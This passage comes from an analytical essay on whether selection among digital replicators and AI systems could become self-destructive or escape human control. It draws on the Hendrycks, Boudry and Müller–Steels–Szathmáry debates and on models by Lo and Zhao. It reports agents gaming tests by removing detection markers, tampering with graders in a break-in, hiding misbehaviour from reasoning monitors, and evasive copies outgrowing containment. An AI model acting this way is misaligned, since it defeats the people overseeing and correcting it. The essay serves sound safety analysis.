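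That number recovered when more compact replicators took over, since these had room for other instructions. The compact replicators also withstood mutations better, so their advantage did not depend only on the tasks. When the researchers removed these replicators' main copying instruction and closely related ones, the population recovered more slowly. When they also removed the tasks, the population had not completed the change to a better replicator after ten million rounds. Faster copying can therefore cause a population to lose other abilities, and whether it regains them may depend on which alternatives are available.

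### Whether any digital population has destroyed itself

None of these experiments clearly shows selection destroying a whole population. *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations* (LaBar and Adami, 2016) reports the closest thing to self-caused extinction. LaBar and Adami ran Avida populations of various sizes for 250,000 generations. Of 100 populations with ten programs each, 47 died out, compared with one of 100 populations of twenty and none of the larger ones.

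In such tiny populations, chance often outweighs selection, so additions to the programs spread even when they were slightly harmful. As the programs grew longer, each copy contained more mutations, until no offspring could reproduce. When LaBar and Adami held the number of mutations per program constant, all 100 populations of ten programs survived. These extinctions are not evolutionary suicide, because the longer programs that caused them evolved through chance rather than adaptation.

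Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention a similar failure in Coreworld, an earlier system. Researchers added a complex self-copying program, which eventually went extinct because of its own copying errors.

*Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (Jain, Reimers and Nichele, 2026) describes grids in which each living cell contains a small neural network that can spread to other cells. Living cells persisted in 20 of 24 combinations of settings. In the other four, all the cells died out within a few dozen generations. Each cell in those runs had a lifespan of four generations and a 50% chance per generation of replacing its network with a mutated copy of a neighbour's. Doubling the lifespan or reducing the chance of replacement to 10% prevented extinction, so the cause was the researchers' settings rather than adaptation.

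Designers also make collapse less likely. In the random-code experiments, the number of programs is fixed, so the population cannot die out even if replicators disappear. Tierra's reaper deletes programs to make room for new ones, which limits growth without threatening extinction. Consumers in nature can eat so much food that it stops growing back, but Tierra keeps supplying processor time however wastefully programs use it.

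In the 2024 random-code experiments, programs cannot damage the system that runs them. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that these experiments use a fixed interpreter, the software that carries out the programs' instructions. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that digital replicators mostly copy a description, while the host system builds from it. In a cell, genes encode the machinery that reads them, so mutations can ruin that machinery.

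The lack of collapses is therefore poor evidence that evolving software is safe. A better test would let programs damage something they all need and let their numbers fall to zero. Researchers could then compare populations that can evolve with ones that cannot, as the yeast experiment compared mixed populations with populations of only producers.

### Accurate copying and the error threshold

Computers can copy far more accurately than cells. Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 why this matters. Suppose that the best sequence leaves *σ* times as many copies as the average of its rivals, that it has *L* units, and that each unit has a chance *u* of being copied wrongly. Ignoring mutations that restore it, selection can preserve the best sequence only if

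*σ*(1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup> > 1

When errors are rare, this means that *L* must be less than about (ln *σ*)/*u*. This limit is the error threshold.

If the best sequence has a twofold advantage and one unit in 1,000 is miscopied, selection can maintain a sequence of about 690 units. According to Boudry and Friederich, DNA copying initially makes about one error in 100,000 units, which would allow a sequence of about 69,000. Proofreading and repair reduce the rate in complex cells to one in 10 billion or less, which raises the limit to at least 6.9 billion.

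Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily kill the population, because less fit sequences may survive. *Evolutionary models for simple biosystems* (2008) distinguishes crossing the threshold from mutational meltdown, in which accumulated harmful mutations drive a population extinct. The mutations shrink the population, and *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* explains that a smaller population loses its fittest members faster. *Does the Red Queen reign in the kingdom of digital organisms?* found meltdown at the end of contests between two groups of digital organisms, but only the losing group died out.

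A high mutation rate can also kill a large population. *Stochastic Modeling and Simulation of Viral Evolution* (2017) contrasts meltdown, which depends on chance in small populations, with lethal mutagenesis, in which a virus mutates so often that extinction is certain.

Ordinary software faces little risk of collapse through accumulated copying errors, because computers can detect nearly all such errors and copy the data again. But accurate copying also preserves dangerous flaws, and it removes the accidental mutations that might help a population survive when conditions change, so someone or something else has to supply the variation.

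### Other differences that change the risk

Backups lower the risk, because people can restore a program after every running copy has gone. An extinct bacterial population can't be restored unless someone kept a sample. But restoring a program doesn't change what selection favours. In the shared-good example, restored members that contributed generously would again lose to those that contributed less. Restoring a backup also requires a working computer and someone able to do it, and these might not survive a wider collapse.

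Running many copies of one design raises the risk that all of them fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Selection did not cause that failure, but the failure shows how identical systems can share a weakness. If a single design had a 10% chance of a fatal flaw, running it on more machines would not lower that chance. If ten designs each had an independent 10% chance, the chance that all ten had a fatal flaw would be one in 10 billion.

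Programs can also exchange working parts. A repair developed for one program can spread to others without the rest of the population dying out first, which helps a population cope with sudden change. In experiments by Cicala and colleagues, programs solved the hardest tasks only when groups with different tasks had occasional contact. Knierim and colleagues still consider a good digital version of biological gene exchange an unsolved problem.

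Harmful parts can also spread when programs exchange components. In 2021, programmers discovered that a flaw in Log4j, a widely used free component, had exposed a vast number of unrelated programs to attack. Exchange also makes groups more alike, which weakens selection among them. In a model by Gárriz and Mirrahimi, direct gene transfer can drive a population extinct, which suggests how severe the harm from exchange could be. Exchange makes it easier to recover from outside shocks but reduces the protection that separate groups provide.

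Planned changes can move a population past a danger that small mutations cannot avoid. For example, an engineer who understood the problem could move the timid prey across the deadly range of foraging effort in one step. But an engineer who misjudged where a threshold lay, or who was trying to win a competition at everyone's expense, could move a healthy population past it in the same way. Planning lowers the risk only if the plan accounts for the whole population.

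Digital evolution is also fast. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* reports that a generation in Avida typically takes a few seconds. At three seconds each, the 250,000 generations that LaBar and Adami ran would take about nine days. The same number of human generations would take over six million years. Fast adaptation helps against outside dangers, but when adaptation itself is the danger, it leaves less time for a shared resource to recover, for healthier groups to replace damaged ones or for people to notice.

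A program can also pass on what it has learned. An animal's experience does not normally rewrite its genes, but developers can build a new AI model from the trained weights of an old one, or train it on the old one's output. The new model doesn't have to learn everything again, and a whole line of models can adjust before any of them fails. Inherited learning lowers the risk from changing conditions, but it also passes on errors.

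### AI models trained on their own output

A language model learns patterns from a large collection of text and uses them to generate new text. If later models learn only from text that earlier ones generated, their errors can accumulate, which researchers call model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that rare material disappeared first and that later models produced increasingly poor text.

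A program that repeatedly learns from its own output can produce less and less varied results, even if nothing selects for less variety. Suppose a program estimates the average and variance of some numbers from a sample of 100, generates 100 new numbers from these estimates, and repeats the process with the new numbers. Each estimate of the variance is on average 1% too low, because the program measures the spread around the sample's average instead of the true average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 37% of the original, and after 500 rounds it is under 1%. This loss resembles genetic drift, in which variants disappear from small populations by chance.

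Adding original data largely prevents the loss. If 10 of the 100 numbers in each round are newly drawn from the original source, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* In a simple statistical model, error grew in proportion to the number of generations when new data replaced the old. When each generation added its output to all the earlier data, error never exceeded about 1.64 times its initial level. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models and image generators.

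*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) is less reassuring. It found that, in simplified models, even a small fixed share of generated data could stop larger training sets from improving performance. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse, which can mean either that a model improves more slowly than it could have or that its output becomes useless.

Developers now deliberately train on a lot of generated data, often after checking it. For example, they can run generated code or verify the answer to a mathematics problem. Such checks add information from outside the model, and AI systems have continued to improve, so repeated training on generated data does not inevitably ruin a model. Rare facts and unusual styles may still disappear, especially if developers cannot tell human writing from generated text.

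### A model of three kinds of evolution

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much inherited learning and deliberate search could speed up adaptation. In the model, each individual chooses between actions A and B once in its life. A succeeds with probability *p*, and B succeeds whenever A fails. Individuals that choose the successful action leave offspring, and the others leave none.

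Everyone faces the same conditions, so a lineage that always chose A would die out the first time B succeeded. A lineage grows fastest if a share *p* of its members choose A. If a different share *f* choose it, the lineage's loss of growth per generation is

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Suppose that *p* rises permanently from 0.5 to 0.8. A lineage that still chooses A half the time has a loss of 0.193, so its growth factor in a typical generation is about 18% smaller than that of a lineage that chooses A 80% of the time. At the start, most of the population belongs to the first lineage and a few individuals to the second.

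With selection alone, each lineage's behaviour stays the same, and the second gradually replaces the first. The population's loss then falls at a long-run rate of 2 × 0.193, or about 0.39 per generation, where a rate of *r* means that the loss shrinks by a factor of e<sup>*r*</sup> each generation.

With inherited learning, the first lineage also moves toward the best behaviour. If it closes half of the gap in each generation, its share of A choices goes from 0.5 to 0.65, then to 0.725. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the loss to about a quarter. In the long run, the loss declines exponentially at a rate of −2 ln(1 − 0.5), or about 1.39, per generation.

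In the third case, which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, the lineage also searches. It creates ten variants in each generation, and an outside evaluator keeps the best one. On an easy problem, each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, anywhere from none to all of it. Learning then closes half of what remains. The search adds 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 5.86, to the rate:

| | Selection alone | With inherited learning | With learning and search |
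|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate per generation | 0.39 | 1.39 | 7.2 |
| Generations to cut the loss a thousandfold | About 18 | About 5 | About 1 |

These times leave out the delay while a rare lineage becomes common. If only one individual in 10,000 starts with the best behaviour, its lineage needs about 48 generations of selection to reach half the population. Learning and search avoid this wait because the common lineage changes too.

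In Lo and Zhao's example, *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, learning closes only a tenth of the gap, and the search tries one variant that can close at most half the gap. Cutting the loss by 99% takes about 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with learning, and 6 with learning and search.

The ranking depends on how well the lineage learns. In the example where *p* rises to 0.8, learning outpaces selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 18% of the gap in each generation. If no variant can close more than half of the gap, search adds at most 1.39 to the rate, even with unlimited variants.

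### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then consider an evaluator that ranks the wrong behaviour above the right one. Search and learning lead the lineage to the wrong behaviour as fast as they would have led it to the right one, and having more variants speeds this up. The lineage's measured performance keeps improving, but its true loss never disappears. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code, as a practical example. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false reports of tool use, without fixing the problem.

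In the model, selection eventually corrects the population, because the lineage that began with the right behaviour keeps it and outgrows the misguided one. Correction is slowest when the evaluator is nearly right. If the best share of A choices is 0.8 but the evaluator's target is 0.7, the misguided lineage has a loss of only 0.026. The population's loss then falls at a long-run rate of about 0.05, so cutting it a thousandfold takes about 134 generations instead of 18.

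Selection corrects a larger error faster, but the error may do more damage first. If each successful individual leaves two offspring, a lineage that chooses A half the time holds its numbers steady. If an evaluator lowers that share to 0.3, the lineage shrinks by about 29% in a typical generation, and the population dies out unless it contains a better-adapted lineage. This resembles evolutionary suicide, except that the evaluator's preference drives the change, so the harmful behaviour does not need to give any individual a reproductive advantage.

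The model simplifies adaptation. It has two lineages, no mutation and one permanent change in conditions. Every variant moves toward the evaluator's target, and the strength of learning and search never changes. The population does not affect its environment, so the model cannot produce a tragedy of the commons.

Selection can correct the error only if there is also a lineage that already has the right behaviour and ignores the evaluator. If AI developers all used the same flawed test, they could move every lineage toward the same wrong behaviour, leaving no better behaviour for selection to favour.

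## Whether selection among AI systems would run away from human control

Developers and customers currently decide which AI systems to copy and which to discard. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that people may lose this control. He reasoned that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens developers' safety efforts. He concluded that the most influential AI systems will tend to be selfish.

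He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the behaviour is intended. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions spare all cubs would soon become rare. In the same sense, an AI system that takes over a person's job behaves selfishly, even if it has no notion of itself.

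### Whether selection makes AI systems selfish

Hendrycks compares AI agents told never to break the law with agents told only not to get caught. The less restricted agents can do everything the others can and can also break the law, so they will sometimes earn more. If companies copy the agents that earn most, the weaker rule spreads. Similarly, a system that is hard to switch off tends to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

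Boudry and Friederich accept that selection favours selfishness in much of the living world, but point out that it has favoured meekness in many dogs, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they have escaped that control. Hendrycks ignored the difference between natural and artificial selection because Lewontin's conditions cover both. Boudry and Friederich agree that the conditions cover both, but reply that they don't determine which traits spread, since that depends on who or what does the selecting.

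This is a good objection to treating the first premise as a general rule. It doesn't show that AI under human control is safe, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim that it does. People have bred some dogs to fight, and armies may select AI systems for how well they kill.

Breeders can also select only for traits they notice. Hendrycks points out that developers who mean to reward true answers end up rewarding answers that people believe to be true, which can favour flattery. A system might also behave well only while developers are testing it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that hides selfish aims must already have them, so concealment cannot explain where selfishness comes from. They add that natural selection could be responsible only if the deception grew over many generations without developers noticing it and selecting against it.

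But deceptive behaviour can evolve without a prior motive. The Avida programs that stopped copying themselves during Ofria's test had no aims to hide. Once they had passed, they multiplied without anyone's help, so behaving differently after the test brought them more copies. A commercial AI model gets more copies only if developers or customers choose it, so hidden bad behaviour would spread only if it made the model more profitable or popular.

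### Whether competition overrides the breeders

Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever AI systems best help them beat their rivals, and to supervise those systems less after months without an error. He thinks competition has already made AI harder to control. In 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself and could also learn other games, but its decisions were harder to explain.

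He also expects a feedback loop in which selfish systems would be more likely to take control from people, who could then do less to prevent selfishness. If this happened, it would be a runaway process, because the spread of selfishness would strengthen the selection that produced it.

Boudry and Friederich answer that foresight makes evolution less Darwinian, and that competition can reward safety. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, and flying has become much safer. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and engineers understand its inner workings less well. But they see no reason why either difference should favour a drive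 for dominance.

The comparison with airlines works best where customers suffer the harm themselves. If an AI system earns money for its owner by harming people who never chose it, customers have less reason to reject it. Like a company that gains by overfishing, the owner may need a fine to change course. So competition can produce harmful AI even when people choose every system. This supports part of Hendrycks's second premise, though a harmful product need not resist control.

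Boudry and Friederich do accept his conclusion for AI systems that copy themselves without supervision and compete for many generations. Such systems could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent systems would leave their own evolution to blind selection when they could plan it. But even if each system planned its own evolution, selection among them would continue, just as planning by each fishing company does not prevent overfishing.

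### Evolvable AI and imperfect control

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The abstract, included in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In breeder scenarios, people control reproduction and set the selection criteria, as they do with domesticated animals. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment, as it did in Tierra.

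The three researchers argue that imperfect attempts to contain an evolving system make it harder to contain, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that a program has a million unauthorised copies, and that one in 1,000 has an inherited change that helps it avoid detection. In each round, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. Each survivor then becomes four copies:

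| Round | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies | Total | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 39,960 | 2,000 | 41,960 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 1,598 | 4,000 | 5,598 | 71% |
| 3 | 64 | 8,000 | 8,064 | 99% |

For two rounds, someone who counted only the total number of copies would think the defenders were winning. By the third round, nearly all the copies are evasive, and their number doubles every round.

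Containment that favours evasive copies can still succeed. If the defenders deleted 80% of the evasive copies as well, those copies would decline by a fifth each round and eventually disappear, unless a better evader arose first. But people cannot know in advance how evasive the next variant will be. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep complete and centralised control over AI reproduction.

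Evolving systems would not need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. *Robot Evolution* points out that robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm, especially if they cooperated. Domesticated organisms have also escaped human control. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that some have established themselves in nature, even though domestication can make organisms less able to thrive there.

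The three researchers think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. In their view, people bred animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or milk flavour, which don't affect how easy they are to control, whereas developers select AI systems for greater cognitive ability, which does affect it. Anyone can also download "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters are public, and modify them for purposes that the original developers tried to rule out.

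Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs play far better than grandmasters but are no harder to control. He also argues that selection by many independent people is still breeding, as it was when medieval farmers each selected their own crops. If users select AI systems for being addictive, the harm comes from human choices, as it does with cigarettes.

Chess programs are a weak test, because they only choose moves in a game. Boudry is right that selection by many users is not necessarily blind. But having many users makes it harder to control how AI systems reproduce, since no developer can recall every copy of a public model, and a single user might let a model copy itself.

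### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026, PNAS published Boudry's commentary *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* They all agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but disagree mainly about how near it is.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry described the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents modify their own code, as edging closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that people choose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. In their reply, Müller and colleagues note that AI systems have copied themselves in tests without being explicitly told to, and say that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but could lead to evolution.

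They also disagree about what testing can achieve. Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that breeders worked this way for thousands of years before anyone understood genetics. But a popular AI system may have millions of users, far more people than a dangerous dog could hurt. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the flaw.

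Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training, and that this could help the systems replicate. Boudry thinks language models produce only the appearance of deception, because they learn from text in which people deceive one another. In biology, deception helps the deceiver's genes spread, but he says a deployed language model does not benefit in this way when its lies succeed.

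That goes too far, since developers are more likely to keep a model and build on it if its false answers please testers or customers. Boudry is right that this helps the model much less directly than false markings help a moth survive. But a person who acts on a false statement may give a system money or access, whether or not a biologist would call the statement deceptive.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that restrictions can do harm too, and he blames precaution about nuclear energy for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. His objection is stronger against broad limits on AI than against this ban, which would not affect most uses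 of AI.

The last dispute is about a comparison with COVID-19. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. They replied that they had meant that people knew how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. On either reading, the comparison does little to show how soon AI might evolve without human control.

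A week after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026) argued in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless they can measure it. They want regulators to ask whether each AI system, together with its tools and memory, can "become a lineage". Developers would have to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and modified models. Systems would not be allowed to acquire cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision.

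These rules would let an inspector find a violation without deciding what counts as evolution. But Rana and Singh don't say how much inheritance or variation is too much, so regulators would still have to set those thresholds.

### Whether present systems meet the conditions

Rana and Singh list five properties to assess. Present AI systems have some of them already:

| Property | Present AI systems |
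|---|---|
| Copying | Companies and users normally decide which systems to copy |
| Inheritance | Trained parameters, prompts, tools and memories can pass to later systems |
| Variation | Engineers plan many of the changes, and some agents revise their own prompts and tools |
| Selection | Developers' tests, customers' choices and profit |
| Outside access | Some agents can use browsers, other software and cloud services |

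This meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for selection, but people do the selecting, as breeders do. An AI system generally cannot leave more copies by escaping or resisting control, because people would have to make those copies.

However, some AI systems produce part of the variation themselves. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it keeps running. These revisions don't give the agent control over which systems people copy.

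Some AI agents have also broken rules on a large scale. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

A break-in like this can do serious damage without any evolution. Selection would favour escape only if agents that got out left lasting copies, the copies inherited whatever had helped the originals escape, and agents better at escaping left more copies than the rest. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a similar standard, arguing that computers cannot evolve into humans' successors unless they copy themselves completely without human help and keep getting better at it. A single escape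 would not establish a self-sustaining population of escaped agents, though it could start one.

### When selection favours AI that helps people

Lo and Zhao modelled what might happen if AI systems and people evolved together. In their model, each AI lineage consists of many copies that share trained parameters and equipment. A copy can spend all its resources on making more copies, which they call self-directed behaviour, or spend some on a service to people, which they call aligned behaviour.

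AI systems' dependence on people isn't enough to make alignment spread. If one lineage makes human society richer, competing lineages share the benefit without contributing to it. Alignment spreads only if people help aligned copies more than self-directed ones.

This matters most after a failure that affects a whole lineage, such as a flaw in its shared software. OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on one mathematics problem, so one fault could affect many copies. If people mainly restore the copies that have helped them, alignment improves a lineage's chance of recovering from such a failure.

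Suppose such a failure occurs about once in 20 cycles of training and use. In a normal cycle, each self-directed copy leaves 1.5 copies and each aligned one leaves 1.35. After a failure, people restore every aligned copy and no others. Over 20 cycles with one failure, a fully self-directed lineage dies out, though it grew fastest before the failure. A fully aligned lineage grows about 300-fold, and a half-aligned one grows about 420-fold.

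If people provide only this help after failures, selection favours an aligned share of

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each cycle, and *c* is the share of its resources that an aligned copy gives up. People restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they direct their help. The last quantity, *a*, is a lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to the help people can give. With *p* at 0.05 and *c* at 0.1, the aligned shares are:

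| People's accuracy | No self-restoration | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 12% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0 |
| 80% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even a lineage that depends entirely on people for restoration evolves no alignment if people can't tell well enough which copies helped them. In this example, once *a* exceeds about 0.53, alignment doesn't evolve even if people identify those copies with perfect accuracy.

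People can do better by also rewarding aligned copies in normal times, for instance with more computing power. Selection favours full alignment if the extra reward an aligned copy can expect, compared with a self-directed one, makes up for what it gives up. This works only if people keep control of something that AI systems need.

### How that advantage can disappear

AI lineages may become less dependent on people by putting resources into their own recovery. When people direct their help with 95% accuracy and *c* is 0.1, each unit of resources that a lineage spends on alignment brings nine times as much restoration as people could give one copy. If a unit spent on self-restoration brought more than that, selection would favour self-restoration instead, and the aligned share would drop abruptly to zero.

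Dependence can also weaken without any new technology. If the number of AI copies doubles while people's total capacity to restore them stays the same, half as much help is available for each copy and *a* doubles. In the top row of the table, a rise in *a* from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the aligned share from 31% to 12%. Lo and Zhao proved that alignment eventually disappears permanently if the AI population can keep growing without human help. If the population can't, failures keep shrinking it, and alignment may return.

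People may also stop directing their help, because checking how AI systems behave takes effort and those who don't check may still enjoy the benefits. In the model, people who check leave fewer descendants if everyone benefits equally, so checking dies out. If checking brings enough private benefit, it can persist once enough people do it, because together they make AI more aligned, which makes checking more worthwhile.

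This part of the model is less convincing because it treats checking as an inherited habit. Governments can pay inspectors from taxes, and the communities Ostrom studied monitored shared resources for centuries. People can also change their rules within a few years, which matters because Lo and Zhao assume 25 to 120 AI generations for every human generation.

Penalties could replace rewards, but severe ones may backfire. Lo and Zhao find that when people judge AI behaviour imperfectly, very strong penalties favour systems that only appear compliant or evade control. An invented example shows how this can happen. Inspectors penalise 90% of self-directed systems, but also 10% of aligned ones by mistake. Helping people costs a system 10 units of growth, and evading inspection costs 15. The average total costs are then:

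| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| 30 | 27 | 13 | 15 |
| 60 | 54 | 16 | 15 |

Selection favours the type with the smallest disadvantage, so only the middle penalty favours alignment. Lo and Zhao cite a similar effect in training. When developers strongly penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, the models learned to hide it.

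Even successful penalties work only while people enforce them. Once enforcement ends, alignment erodes unless people keep giving aligned systems an advantage in some other way. Controlling the systems' reproduction may give people time to establish such advantages.

### Harm to people and the collapse of AI's own support

Partly aligned AI may still do people more harm than good. Suppose a unit of aligned activity helps people as much as a unit of self-directed activity harms them. If 38% of AI activity is aligned, every 100 units do 38 units of good and 62 of harm. A human population that would grow on its own can withstand the net harm while AI is rare, but may decline as AI becomes more common. In Lo and Zhao's model, people can die out if AI keeps growing without their help.

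That would be a catastrophe for people, but AI would not have destroyed itself. An AI population destroys itself only if it ruins something it still needs. Human society could be one such thing, since people build and run the power stations and chip factories that AI depends on.

Hendrycks's argument mainly supports the possibility of harm to people. He also argues that unrestrained evolution would be bad for AI systems, because they might become locked in arms races that waste resources. Trees competing for height are in a similar position, since the competition leaves them all worse off but doesn't kill the forest. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also warn about AI that replaces or dominates people. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports their concern that self-replicating AI would eventually divert resources vital to human survival, such as energy.

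The argument that selection among AI systems would be self-destructive requires the systems to keep depending on people while selection favours behaviour that harms people. This could happen, because a lineage that restrains itself bears the whole disadvantage of doing so while its rivals share the benefit. AI generations are also short, so harmful behaviour could spread before people had time to adapt.

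In Lo and Zhao's model, these pressures don't cause extinction as long as AI lineages cannot restore themselves. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer AI copies after each failure. The AI population then shrinks too and does less harm, so some people always remain. But the model assumes that people have the same underlying growth rate however few they are. Chip factories and power grids may need a minimum number of skilled workers, which would create a threshold like the critical density in models of evolutionary suicide. AI could then destroy the industry that supports it even if many people survived.

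Boudry is more optimistic, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and decades of competition between computer viruses and their opponents have not ended in catastrophe. The comparison with parasites is reasonable for AI that still depends on people. But a pathogen can destroy one host species and survive in another, and AI systems that ran their own power stations and factories could similarly survive without people. As they became more independent, their evolution would be less likely to destroy them, but people would lose the protection they had while the systems needed them.
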